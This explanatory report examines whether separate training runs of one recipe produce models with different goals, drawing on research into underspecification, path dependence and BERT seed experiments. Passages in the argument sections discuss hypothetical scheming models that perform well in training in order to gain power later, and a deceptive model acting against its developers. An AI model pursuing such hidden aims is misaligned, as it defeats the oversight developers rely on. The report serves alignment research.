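# Whether independent training runs of one recipe produce different goals

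## Recipes, runs, seeds and what counts as a different goal

A neural network learns its behaviour from data, and chance affects that learning at several points. A developer who trains a network twice with the same data, code and objective normally gets two different models. They usually score about the same on tests, but they may pursue different goals in situations that training left open. To find out whether they do, researchers train many models this way and compare their behaviour.

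In this report, a *recipe* is everything a developer specifies about training: the data, the architecture (the network's layout), the objective, the code and the settings. A *run* is one complete execution of a recipe and produces one model. The *seed* is the number that determines a run's random choices. It is not part of the recipe, so two runs of one recipe can have different seeds.

The answer matters to anyone who hopes to use several AI models to check one another. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that redundant protections add safety only to the extent that they do not all fail in the same way. Models that share a wrong goal can fail together, so a developer cannot rely on one to catch another's failures.

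### How a model gets its behaviour

A network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. Before training starts, the code fills in the weights at random. It then shuffles the training data and feeds it through in small batches. For each batch it computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the network did, and the gradient of that loss, which gives the direction in which to nudge each weight so that the loss falls. Every weight moves a small step that way and the next batch comes in. In symbols, with w for the weights, B for the batch and η for the size of the step:

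w(t+1) = w(t) − η · ∇L(w(t), B(t))

Training repeats this line many times and returns the weights it has when it stops. The developer picks the loss and the data, but no one writes down a goal for the model. If the model has goals, they are a by-product of the weights that happened to lower the loss.

Language models go through the training loop in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict text from an enormous collection, and the result is a *base model*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this phase takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The time and hardware required largely explain why few people have pretrained a large model twice just to see what changes.

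*Post-training*, which covers all training after that, turns the base model into an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) divides it into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model examples of good answers and mostly teaches it form. Preference tuning teaches it taste, typically through a *reward model*, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which outputs people prefer. The third kind uses a program, such as a unit test, to score outputs. When post-training uses reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, the reward model or program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

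### Where chance gets in

The formula above shows two places where randomness enters training: the initial weights, w(0), and the sequence of batches, which depends on the shuffle. Some recipes add more, for example by randomly altering the training images or switching off random parts of the network at each step.

Reinforcement learning adds a source of randomness that feeds back into training. A language model picks each word by a weighted random draw, so it writes different attempts at the same problem, and it then learns from those attempts. If the model in one run happens to find a good trick early, it gets rewarded for the trick and uses it more, so its later training data differs from that of a run where the model missed the trick.

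The last source of variation is the computer's arithmetic, which lies below the level of the recipe. Computers round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chips that do thousands of additions in parallel do not always do them in the same order, and a different machine or batch size can also change the order. Setting a seed does not fix the order. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) notes that users of one widely used library cannot seed its nondeterministic operations, though they can switch them off and lose about 15 percent in speed.

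How much each source of randomness matters depends on the kind of training and on what one measures. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) examined the sources separately for an image generator, using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones (lower is better). Across 25 runs that differed in everything random, the score averaged 34.7 with a standard deviation of 0.44. When only one source varied, the standard deviation was 0.34 for the noise that this type of generator adds at each training step, 0.29 for the initial weights, and 0.22 for the data order. Different starting weights, which is what "a different seed" is commonly taken to mean, therefore account for only part of the effect.

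They also retrained the generator 24 times with every seed identical, so the runs differed only through rounding differences between parallel chips. The final weights typically differed by 5 to 6 percent, but the standard deviation of the scores was only 0.05, less than the variation from drawing fresh images from a single network, which suggests that different weights need not produce different behaviour.

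Small differences between runs seem to matter more in reinforcement learning. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) kept the seed and the data order fixed and changed only how the code split each batch into chunks, which would have made no difference in exact arithmetic. The resulting language models solved their task at broadly similar rates but differed greatly in a behaviour that the reward did not score. Feng and colleagues think that tiny differences grow because the model keeps learning from its own outputs. The choice of measure probably matters too, because an image-quality score is close to what the generator's training optimises, and runs are likely to agree on what training optimises.

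### Underspecification

A recipe is *underspecified* when it can return many models that score equally well in testing but behave differently elsewhere. This use of the term comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), a large Google study whose simplest example does not involve a neural network.

The standard model for forecasting an epidemic has two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass the disease on, and D, the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the first few weeks of data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give growth of 0.2 a day and fit the early case counts equally well. But with the first pair, each infected person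 initially infects three others, and about 30 percent of the population is ill at the peak. With the second, each initially infects 1.2 others, and the peak is about 1.5 percent. A fitting procedure given only the early data will return one pair or the other depending on where its search began.

Developers normally test a model on held-out data, a random portion of the data that they set aside before training. This test cannot expose the problem. In the epidemic example, the held-out days would come from the same early weeks, when both forecasts are right, and more data from those weeks would not distinguish them either. Developers would have to test the forecasts *out of distribution*, on inputs unlike those seen in training, and know in advance which inputs would reveal the difference.

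Retraining with new seeds is one way to look for underspecification, though D'Amour and colleagues are careful not to overstate what it can establish. If the runs differ in some behavior, the recipe did not determine that behavior. If they all behave alike, training may have settled the matter, or the data may have left it open while the network's built-in leanings, such as a tendency to learn whatever is easiest, pushed every run toward the same result. In the second case, all the runs can share a behavior the developer never wanted. The question of *path dependence* is how often the outcome depends on the details of a particular run and how often it depends on these leanings.

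### What counts as a different goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goals in terms of behaviour. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in a given setting if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well. The model does not have to represent the goal internally or want anything. The paper uses "capability" more broadly, for any task that the model could quickly learn to do well with a little tuning.

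Shah and colleagues give the example of a small grid game. The agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which are worth no points but destroy a monster on contact. They trained an agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In episodes that short, "collect shields while there are monsters" and "collect shields" lead to much the same moves. They then let the agent play for 200 steps. Shields were worthless once it had destroyed the monsters, but it kept collecting them at the expense of apples. An agent trained on longer episodes did this far less.

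Collecting shields was a *proxy goal*, an aim that earned reward in training because it coincided there with the intended goal. *Goal misgeneralization* is the competent pursuit of a proxy goal when it no longer coincides with the intended one. Another agent in the same paper shows how this differs from a failure of capability. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided obstacles as it followed the new partner and collected repeated penalties.

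For a comparison between runs this gives a workable test. Two models have different goals if both are competent and they choose differently, in a consistent way, where training did not decide between two aims. If one shield-gathering agent turned to the apples after the last monster died and its twin from another seed kept going for shields, that would count. Several other differences would not:

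- Different errors. Two image classifiers that misread different blurry photographs are both trying and failing at the same task.
- Different styles. One assistant may write longer answers than another and still recommend the same thing.
- Different insides. Two networks can have unrelated weights, or encode a concept in different places, and still make the same choice every time.

In practice, a model's behaviour is often consistent with more than one goal, so an experimenter who names the model's goal is picking the most plausible candidate. Much of the best evidence on retraining concerns errors, because errors are easy to count. This evidence shows how much the seed can change behaviour that training left undetermined, but it bears on goals only by analogy.

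### Five runs of an uncertain recipe

A model is *misaligned* if it pursues an aim its developer did not intend. Suppose a developer does not know whether a new recipe is good or bad, and the two are equally likely. A bad recipe yields a misaligned model 95 percent of the time, and a good one does so 5 percent of the time. The developer trains five models with five different seeds, hoping that at least one will turn out well.

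Each run is misaligned with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. The five runs are not independent, because they all come from the same recipe. Taking the two cases separately, the probability that all five are misaligned is 0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.05⁵, or about 0.39. This is about twelve times the probability if the runs were independent, which would be 0.5⁵, or about 0.03.

The *cross-run correlation* measures how much more likely a run is to have a property when another run has it than when the other run lacks it. Here, the second run is misaligned with probability 0.905 if the first is misaligned and 0.095 if it is not, so the correlation is the difference, 0.81. More generally, if q is the recipe's unknown rate of misaligned models and p is the developer's expected value of q, the correlation is the variance of q divided by p(1 − p). In each row below, a single run has a 0.5 probability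 of being misaligned, and only the uncertainty about the recipe changes.

| The recipe's rate of misaligned models (two values equally likely) | Cross-run correlation | Probability that all five runs are misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 100% or 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 95% or 5% | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| 75% or 25% | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 60% or 40% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 50% for certain | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Five seeds give five independent chances only in the bottom row, where the developer knows that the recipe leaves the outcome to luck. In the rows above, the main unknown is the recipe itself, and all its runs share that unknown however many there are. Even with 20 runs of the 95-or-5 recipe, the probability that all of them are misaligned is 0.18.

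Changing the seed changes only the behavior that the recipe doesn't determine. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this on a small scale with the harmless phrase "Thanks for the question." When the training examples contained the phrase but gave no rule for when to use it, its frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0 to 90 percent across runs. When they tied the phrase to an explicit marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end.

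The table shows only whether a run is misaligned. Two misaligned runs might have different wrong aims, and then one could perhaps still expose the other. But the same arithmetic applies to each wrong aim, so if the recipe makes one especially likely, its runs will tend to share it. Software engineers met a similar problem decades ago, when they hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the classic trial, in which 27 programmers at two universities worked from one specification without talking to each other. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

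Correlation has one use for the developer, who can learn about the other runs by examining one closely when the runs resemble each other. In the 95-or-5 case, finding that one run is misaligned raises the probability that the whole recipe is bad from 0.5 to 0.95, before anyone has paid for the other four.

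## Arguments for expecting the same goal or different goals

Researchers argued about whether AI systems would have the same goals well before most of the retraining experiments were run. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued for similarity around the time of GPT-3, an early large language model. He expected the advanced AI systems in use at any one time to be about equally *aligned*, meaning that either nearly all of them would pursue what their developers intended or nearly all would not.

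Most of Hubinger's reasons are economic. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so a developer that has one will deploy many copies and fine-tune them for new jobs instead of starting again. Most other organisations will buy or license that model. The few that build a rival, such as a government that does not want to depend on a foreign system, will probably copy the method that worked, because a failed run is expensive. Developers will also use their current models to help build the next ones, and he expected the new models to inherit the old models' alignment.

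Only the point about rivals copying a method concerns separate training runs. Copies of one model automatically share its goals, and its fine-tuned versions all belong to one *lineage*, meaning a base model and all models trained from it. Hubinger could therefore be right about the economics even if two separate runs of one recipe tended to produce different goals.

One commenter agreed that AI systems would share algorithms but did not think this would make them similarly aligned. Developers fine-tune on different data for different tasks, as they were already doing with GPT-3, and the commenter expected alignment to depend heavily on that data. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters only up to a point. Once a model is general enough to do every task a developer needs, he argued, fine-tuning only has to direct it to one of them. He did not expect this to change whether the model is trying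 to do the tasks it gets or has some other aim.

That reply assumes a model has an aim definite enough to survive fine-tuning. When the commenter asked how such models would differ from GPT-3, Hubinger accepted the suggestion that they would be *mesa-optimizers*, trained networks that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective. He added that he was quite uncertain.

One commenter also argued that misaligned models would rarely share goals, because when training fails to instil the intended goal, the one that results is probably random. Hubinger thought that such goals would look random to people but differ little between runs, because they come mostly from the training process's built-in tendencies, known as its *inductive bias*. If developers kept the basic process the same, he expected each run to produce much the same proxy goals, typically the simplest ones or the quickest to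 compute.

Models with identical goals might still not be allies. The commenter who raised fine-tuning pointed out that people are built very much alike and still fail to coordinate. Two identical systems can also come into conflict if each wants something for itself. Hubinger expected AI systems to coordinate better than people do, but the only mechanism he gave was their similarity.

### Path dependence

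The disagreement about random aims is partly about path dependence, which Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) define in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. They were mostly agnostic about how strong path dependence is and wrote the post to encourage experiments.

A network with two weights is enough to show the mechanisms on both sides. Suppose it learns to score objects, and every object in training is either both round and red, with a correct score of 1, or neither, with a correct score of 0. Its output is

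score = 2a · round + b · red

where "round" and "red" are each 1 or 0. The factor of 2 stands for roundness being the easier property to see. If training starts with both weights near zero, a grows twice as fast as b, and both stop when 2a + b = 1, at a = 0.4 and b = 0.2. The network then gives a round blue object 0.8 and a square red one 0.2, so it prefers round things.

Now suppose the developer first shows it a few objects that are red but not round, each with a correct score of 1. The weight b rises to 1 while a stays near zero. When the ordinary data arrive, the network already scores every object correctly, so the gradient is zero and a never grows. The network fits the ordinary data as well as it did in the earlier example, but its scores now depend almost entirely on redness. The main mechanism for high path dependence is that a feature learned early removes the error that would have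 driven the network to learn another. Hebbar and Hubinger also mention features that take many steps to build and are useless until complete. A network may find such a feature only if it already has most of the parts.

Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, reverses the result. The smallest pair of weights that fits the data is a = 0.4 and b = 0.2. With a small amount of decay, the network slowly drifts close to that pair wherever it started, so it ends up preferring round things again.

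Hebbar and Hubinger suggest that early structure in large networks could disappear more abruptly, through phase changes like "grokking", in which a network that has long since fitted its training data suddenly begins to generalise and new internal machinery replaces the old. In the comments, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, offered some evidence for low path dependence. Language models of many sizes suddenly form induction heads at around the same point in training. These components look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. He added that the timing seemed very sensitive to how the model encodes word positions.

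Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, applies the same distinction to goals. In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, he considers schemers, models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. If training favours one type of model strongly enough and can always reach it by small steps, the order in which goals appear doesn't matter. In that case, a model might first acquire long-term goals and then lose them because scheming takes extra computation. Or it might start with reward as its goal and become a schemer because a schemer's goal can be simpler.

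If early goals have a lasting effect, a model's final goal could depend on what it happens to want when it first understands its situation. Carlsmith notes that a great many long-term goals would give a model reason to scheme, so one of them may be close to whatever goal the model has early on. Two runs with slightly different early goals could then both produce schemers that have different final goals but score equally well in training.

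Path dependence covers several properties that need not go together, and Hebbar and Hubinger ask about them separately. Three of them bear directly on retraining:

- *Variance across runs.* How much do the final models differ if only the seed changes?
- *Sensitivity to small changes in the setup.* If two laboratories follow broadly the same approach but every detail of implementation differs, how similar are their models?
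- *Distinct clusters.* When models differ, do they spread along a continuum or fall into a few types?

Hebbar and Hubinger guessed that the properties are correlated and said they had no proof.

The number of runs a developer would need depends partly on whether the runs' goals fall into clusters. If 90 percent of runs acquire one aim and 10 percent another, two runs will have different aims only 18 percent of the time, and the developer would have to train about ten to expect one of the rarer type. If each run settles into its type early, the developer could examine the runs partway through and finish only the ones worth having. This early check would not work if late phase changes are common.

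The answer may depend on the training process. Robert Kirk, another commenter on the post, thought that some training processes are highly path dependent and others are not, and Hubinger agreed. Kirk pointed to reinforcement learning, where different seeds often give quite different results. He also noted that low path dependence is hard to establish, because one would have to show that two models are equivalent on practically every input.

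### The simplicity argument

The most developed argument that runs will produce the same goal begins with untrained networks. A network with random weights computes some function from inputs to outputs, and some functions come up far more often than others. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argued that the bias towards simple functions is exponential, and so strong that it is probably the main reason trained networks generalise.

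Let P(f) be the probability that random weights give the function f. Now keep only the random networks that get every example in a training set S right. Among these, by Bayes' rule, the probability of f is

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise,

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. The data eliminate functions but do not change the relative odds of those that remain. As *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) puts it, the bias in the prior "is translated over to the posterior".

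Suppose training picks a function f with a probability that roughly halves for each extra bit needed to describe f, and that two goals both fit the data. If one goal takes five fewer bits to describe than the other, training is 32 times as likely to pick it, and two independent runs would have different goals only about 6 percent of the time. If the goals are equally simple, two runs would differ half the time.

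If training favors simpler goals, most seeds of the shield-gathering agent of Shah and colleagues would probably learn the unwanted goal, because "collect shields" is a shorter description than "collect shields while there are monsters". But a goal that is short to describe in English may not be simple for a network, so the odds can't be inferred from the wording.

Networks are trained by the update rule described earlier, called *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) when batches are drawn randomly, rather than by drawing random weights until some fit the training data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether SGD and random drawing give the same functions. They trained a small network a million times, from fresh random weights, to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They stopped each run once the network classified all 10,000 training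 images correctly, then recorded how it labelled 100 held-out images.

There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images as odd or even. A few tens of these accounted for 90 percent of the runs. Mingard and colleagues also estimated what random sampling would give, using an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks, and the same few tens dominated. For the common labellings, the probabilities under training and under random sampling usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The researchers found similar correlations with other optimisers and on clothing images and film reviews, along with smaller differences that depended on the settings.

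This striking agreement is weaker evidence about goals than it first appears. The networks got about two images in 100 wrong, so the common labellings differ mainly in which few hard images they miss. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so a longer test would have split the runs into many more groups. More importantly, the held-out images came from the same collection as the training images, so the test could not expose underspecification.

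Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think it "likely false" that training real networks is exact Bayesian sampling. An exact sampler would have to run for an unrealistically long time, and ordinary optimisers do not settle in proportion to volume within a single valley of the loss landscape. They endorse the weaker claim that training ends up in each low-loss region about as often as that region's share of the initial weights would suggest. If this weaker claim holds and networks with one aim occupy 97 percent of the relevant volume, about 97 percent of seeds should produce networks with that aim.

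They also suggest that adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight, partly undo the preference for simple functions. If so, the argument is weaker for large models, which developers normally train with such optimisers. Mingard and colleagues did find close agreement with Adam, but in much smaller networks.

Other critics doubt that volume explains the success of training at all. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two results that seem to conflict. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted up to 32 examples, and these networks generalised worse than ones trained by gradient descent. Yang and colleagues used far more data and a sampling method from physics, and in many of their tests typical low-loss networks generalised at least as well as trained ones. Pakman and colleagues tested intermediate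 amounts of data (30, 300 and 600 training images) on small networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. The advantage of gradient training generally shrank as the data grew, which suggests that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce.

This dispute has limited bearing on retraining, because the architecture and the optimiser are both part of the recipe and every seed gets the biases of both. Runs would learn different goals if those biases were too weak to favour one goal over another, and neither side has measured whether they are. More data would not help decide between an intended goal and a proxy that coincide throughout training.

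### Agreement across seeds and resistance to change

Even if a hundred seeds all give the same behaviour, the outcome may still be easy to change. When the two-weight network starts from random weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, it scores a round blue object between 0.77 and 0.83 on virtually every seed, and it prefers round things on every seed. Yet without weight decay, a few early examples of red things that are not round permanently reverse the preference.

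A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post gave a similar example with a real two-layer network, 500 neurons wide, trained on toy data. The commenter penalized large weights for about the first 100 steps and then removed the penalty. The network learned a different boundary between the two classes than it did without the penalty, and kept that boundary for at least 5,000 more steps.

The commenter's general point was that an outcome can be very rare among seeds and still be easy to reach on purpose. Suppose only one seed in 10¹⁵ would give a certain result. Finding it by luck would take about 10¹⁵ runs, but specifying it takes only about 50 bits of information, since 2⁵⁰ is roughly 10¹⁵, and a simple change to training can supply that much. Another commenter agreed that a process can be stable under new seeds and still easy to redirect, but would not call this path dependence, because the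 path makes no difference under the training process's own randomness.

If a hundred seeds all give the same result, seeds that would give a different one probably make up less than 3 percent of the total, because at 3 percent or more the chance of seeing none in a hundred would be below 5 percent. This estimate doesn't apply to a recipe with different early data, or to a second laboratory's version of the same recipe. Feng and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning even a change in how the code splits its batches can matter.

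Wide variation in a behaviour between seeds does not show that a developer can control it, because the behaviour may depend on thousands of small accidents that the developer cannot identify or use. If different seeds produce the same goal, someone who wants models with independent goals has a reason to try changing the recipe instead of training with more seeds. They would still have to find a change that affects the goal and check that later training does not erase it.

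### Whether larger models vary less

Another argument for similarity comes from statistics. Suppose one trains a model many times and looks at its prediction for a single input. The average squared error has three parts:

error = (average prediction − truth)² + variance of the predictions + noise in the data

The first part is the squared *bias*, the error that all the runs share on average. The variance is the average squared distance between a run and the average of all runs, and the average squared difference between two independent runs is twice the variance. In neural networks, the variance can peak and then fall as the network grows past the size at which it can fit all its training data, although textbooks long taught that larger models have less bias and more variance. Pakman and colleagues cite evidence that both parts may shrink with size.

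If that continues, larger models should agree more, and researchers have since measured this directly in language models. But the theoretical result is about predictions on data like the training data, and the runs it averages over often differ in their training examples as well as their seeds. Low variance also doesn't remove errors that all the runs share, so very large models might all learn the same proxy goal.

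### What different goals would be worth

In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the hope that with enough different AIs, a few will turn out well or the AIs will keep one another in check. They argue that a thousand AIs could each have a slightly different strange goal, but this would not help people if none of the AIs cared about people. They allow that if developers could make one AI in ten good, the good ones might strike a deal on humanity's behalf, but they think current methods come nowhere near that rate.

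Independence between runs helps little if each run is very likely to be misaligned. If the chance is 99 percent, five independent runs are all misaligned 95 percent of the time. A developer who thinks the chance is 50 percent would expect all five to be misaligned only about 3 percent of the time, so much of the disagreement is about how often training goes wrong.

Different goals could still be useful even if all the models are misaligned. Hubinger described a deceptive model that is not yet sure it could get away with acting against its developers. If it expects a rival with different goals to act first, or expects its developers to replace it with such a model, it may act too early and get caught, which would warn everyone. Models that share a goal don't have this reason to hurry, so they can wait until they are likely to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares's reply does not address this use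 of diversity. Hubinger's argument is weakened, however, by the fact that models with different goals can also work together for a time, as one of his commenters observed of factions in war.

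## Image classifiers and BERT: equal test scores, different behaviour

The foundational experiments on retraining all date from before 2025, most from 2019 to 2022. Researchers ran them on image classifiers and on BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. A user adds a small output layer, called a classification head, to BERT and fine-tunes the network to sort sentences into categories, not to hold conversations. Models of this size need little enough compute that researchers can train them dozens of times, and tests already existed for which of several possible rules such a model follows.

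### Stress tests on image models

In every field they studied, D'Amour and colleagues trained a set of models from nearly identical recipes, usually changing only the seed, and checked that all of them scored about the same on held-out data. Then they ran *stress tests*, which use inputs chosen to probe a property that ordinary testing misses. If scores vary much more on the stress test than on the ordinary one, the recipe does not determine that property. In their epidemic example, the equivalent would be to check the two forecasts against the later weeks, when they diverge.

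In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out photographs. The stress tests used photographs that a program had pixelated, blurred or altered in contrast or brightness. On some of these tests, accuracy varied between copies by orders of magnitude more than on the clean photographs. A model's result on one kind of damage could also be a poor guide to its result on another, so the runs did not simply divide into good and bad ones. The same pattern appeared in thirty fine-tunings of a larger model that Google had pretrained on 300 million images.

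The medical results are similar but less clear. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs and ten to recognise skin conditions. The eye models varied more on images from a camera type missing from their training data than ordinary testing would suggest. The skin models had stable overall accuracy, but their accuracy varied for patients of particular skin types. That variation looked systematic only for type IV, and accuracy measured on a small group of patients is noisy.

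Another of their examples comes closer to a difference in the rule that models learn. Models that predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records could rely on the patient's physiology or on traces of how the hospital operates. Seemingly harmless choices in training changed how much the models relied on each.

Some of the spread in test scores between runs is always noise from using a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this noise from real differences in 1,000 fine-tunings of BERT to recognise paraphrases. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited one. About 93 percent of the variance between runs therefore came from the particular sentences in the test set. For a larger version of BERT, the standard deviation was 2.24 points on the test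 set and an estimated 2.08 on an unlimited one, so most of the variance between its runs was real. Larger models therefore don't always vary less, although the cause here seems to be that fine-tuning the larger version is unstable.

A real difference between seeds may still be confined to one set of inputs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures how often one can prove that no small change to an image will alter a classifier's answer. On handwritten digits, seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another, with a correlation of at least 96.6 percent. On a dataset called Mars Frost, the correlation fell as low as 31.1 percent. A developer who picks the best seed on one test set may therefore get little benefit from it on other inputs.

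### A hundred fine-tunings of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned a hundred copies of one pretrained BERT on MNLI and compared the rules the copies learned. MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether the first sentence of each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the classification head and the order of the training examples.

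A model can get many sentence pairs right by answering that the first sentence implies the second whenever every word of the second appears in the first. This shortcut works for "The doctor and the lawyer left" and "The doctor left." It fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which contain the same words, though neither implies the other.

On ordinary held-out pairs, all hundred runs scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. They also made many of the same mistakes. On average, two runs gave the same answer on 93.1 percent of pairs; if their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on at most 73 percent. On 526 of the 9,815 pairs, all hundred runs were wrong. Some of those pairs are arguably mislabelled, but others look easy, such as "Clearly, yes" followed by "Obviously, the answer is yes."

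McCoy and colleagues then gave the models sentences from HANS, a test set designed to expose shortcuts of this kind. The runs were fairly consistent on five of its six main categories. They diverged on the sixth, where every word of the second sentence appears in the first but the first does not imply the second. It has five subtypes, shown here with made-up examples:

| Subtype | First sentence → false conclusion | Lowest run | Highest run | Average |
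|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject and object | The cook thanked the pilot. → The pilot thanked the cook. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The cook beside the pilot saw the nurse. → The nurse saw the pilot. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The cook called the pilot who the nurse knew. → The pilot called the nurse. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | The cook saw the pilot and the nurse. → The pilot saw the nurse. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
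| Passive | The cook was thanked by the pilot. → The cook thanked the pilot. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Across the whole category, accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 percent and averaged 28, where guessing would give 50. The seed greatly affected how strictly a run followed the shortcut, but most runs tended to follow it, and none of the hundred did much better than guessing. Every run failed on passives, so the seed made little difference there.

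McCoy and colleagues suspect that the loss has many low points that such a network is equally likely to reach, so where a run ends up depends on small chance differences. To make runs more consistent, they suggest changing the recipe, either by using models with stronger built-in biases or by training on data that cover more kinds of sentence.

Even when most seeds fail in the same way, a few may not. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 small networks on a task that required combining known steps in new ways. Most failed, but a few generalised well.

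### Separate regions of weight space

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the weights of the same hundred models. They took two models at a time, with weights w_A and w_B, and formed mixtures of them:

w(α) = α · w_A + (1 − α) · w_B, with α between 0 and 1

Two models lie in the same valley of the loss landscape, called a *basin*, if the loss stays low all the way from one to the other. A rise in the loss between them is called a barrier.

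Two models can have opposite preferences with no barrier between them. The two-weight network described earlier preferred round things at a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, and red things at a = 0 and b = 1. Every mixture of those settings also satisfies 2a + b = 1 and fits the ordinary data. A barrier can also lie between two models that behave identically. A network that multiplies its input by u × v does the same thing at u = v = 1 as at u = v = −1, but the halfway mixture, u = v = 0, always outputs zero.

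In the BERT models, however, the barriers did match differences in behaviour. Juneja and colleagues sorted the runs into two groups by the size of the barriers between runs, using only the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs. The 12 models in the smaller group averaged 9.6 percent accuracy on the HANS sentences where the word-overlap shortcut fails, while the larger group averaged 30.1 percent. On ordinary pairs, the averages were nearly equal, at 83.9 and 84.4 percent.

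Neither group had learned the intended rule. The smaller group treated sentences much like unordered bags of words. The larger group was more sensitive to grammar, but it tended to assume that any complete clause inside the first sentence was true. A model that does this would conclude from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept.

At these proportions, two random runs would fall into different groups about 21 percent of the time. But based on the averages and spreads that Juneja and colleagues give, group membership explains only about 30 percent of the variance in accuracy on those HANS sentences, and the rest is variation within the groups.

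To see whether longer training would move models out of the worse group, the researchers tracked a hundred BERT models fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions. Models near the boundary between the groups sometimes drifted towards the larger one, while those near the centre of either group became more firmly settled there. This favours the path-dependent side of the earlier argument, and a developer might be able to tell partway through a run which rule the model will end up with. But the difference between the groups was small on this task, with scores of 0.436 and 0.424 out of 1 on a test with rearranged words.

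Changes to the recipe could remove most of the grouping. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer and with slightly different settings, showed no clear groups and did better on the word-overlap sentences. Training the classification head alone before fine-tuning the whole network also made BERT's runs more alike. Juneja and colleagues note that a committee of such models would be less useful, since its members would differ less.

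Earlier work on image classifiers had mostly found that separate runs end in the same basin, once neurons that do the same job in different places are matched up. D'Amour and colleagues still found large differences between image classifiers in stress tests, so runs that end in the same basin can probably behave differently.

### Twenty-five pretrainings of BERT

All the MNLI runs started from the same pretrained weights, and McCoy and colleagues guessed that the runs would vary even more if the pretraining were repeated too. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times, with new initial weights and a new data order each time. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips.

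As a case study, Sellam and colleagues measured gender bias in how BERT models work out whom a pronoun refers to. The test uses template sentences about 60 occupations, each with male, female and neutral pronouns. They trained five small classifiers on top of each BERT and scored how readily each classifier linked an occupation to male or female pronouns. They correlated these scores with official statistics on the share of men and women in each occupation. A correlation of 0 means the scores do not follow the statistics, and 1 means they follow them perfectly.

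Accuracy was similar for every pretraining seed, at 62.6 ± 1.2 percent, but the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Some of this spread came from training the small classifiers, and much of it came from the pretraining seed. As in the word-overlap result, the seed changed the strength of the bias but not its direction.

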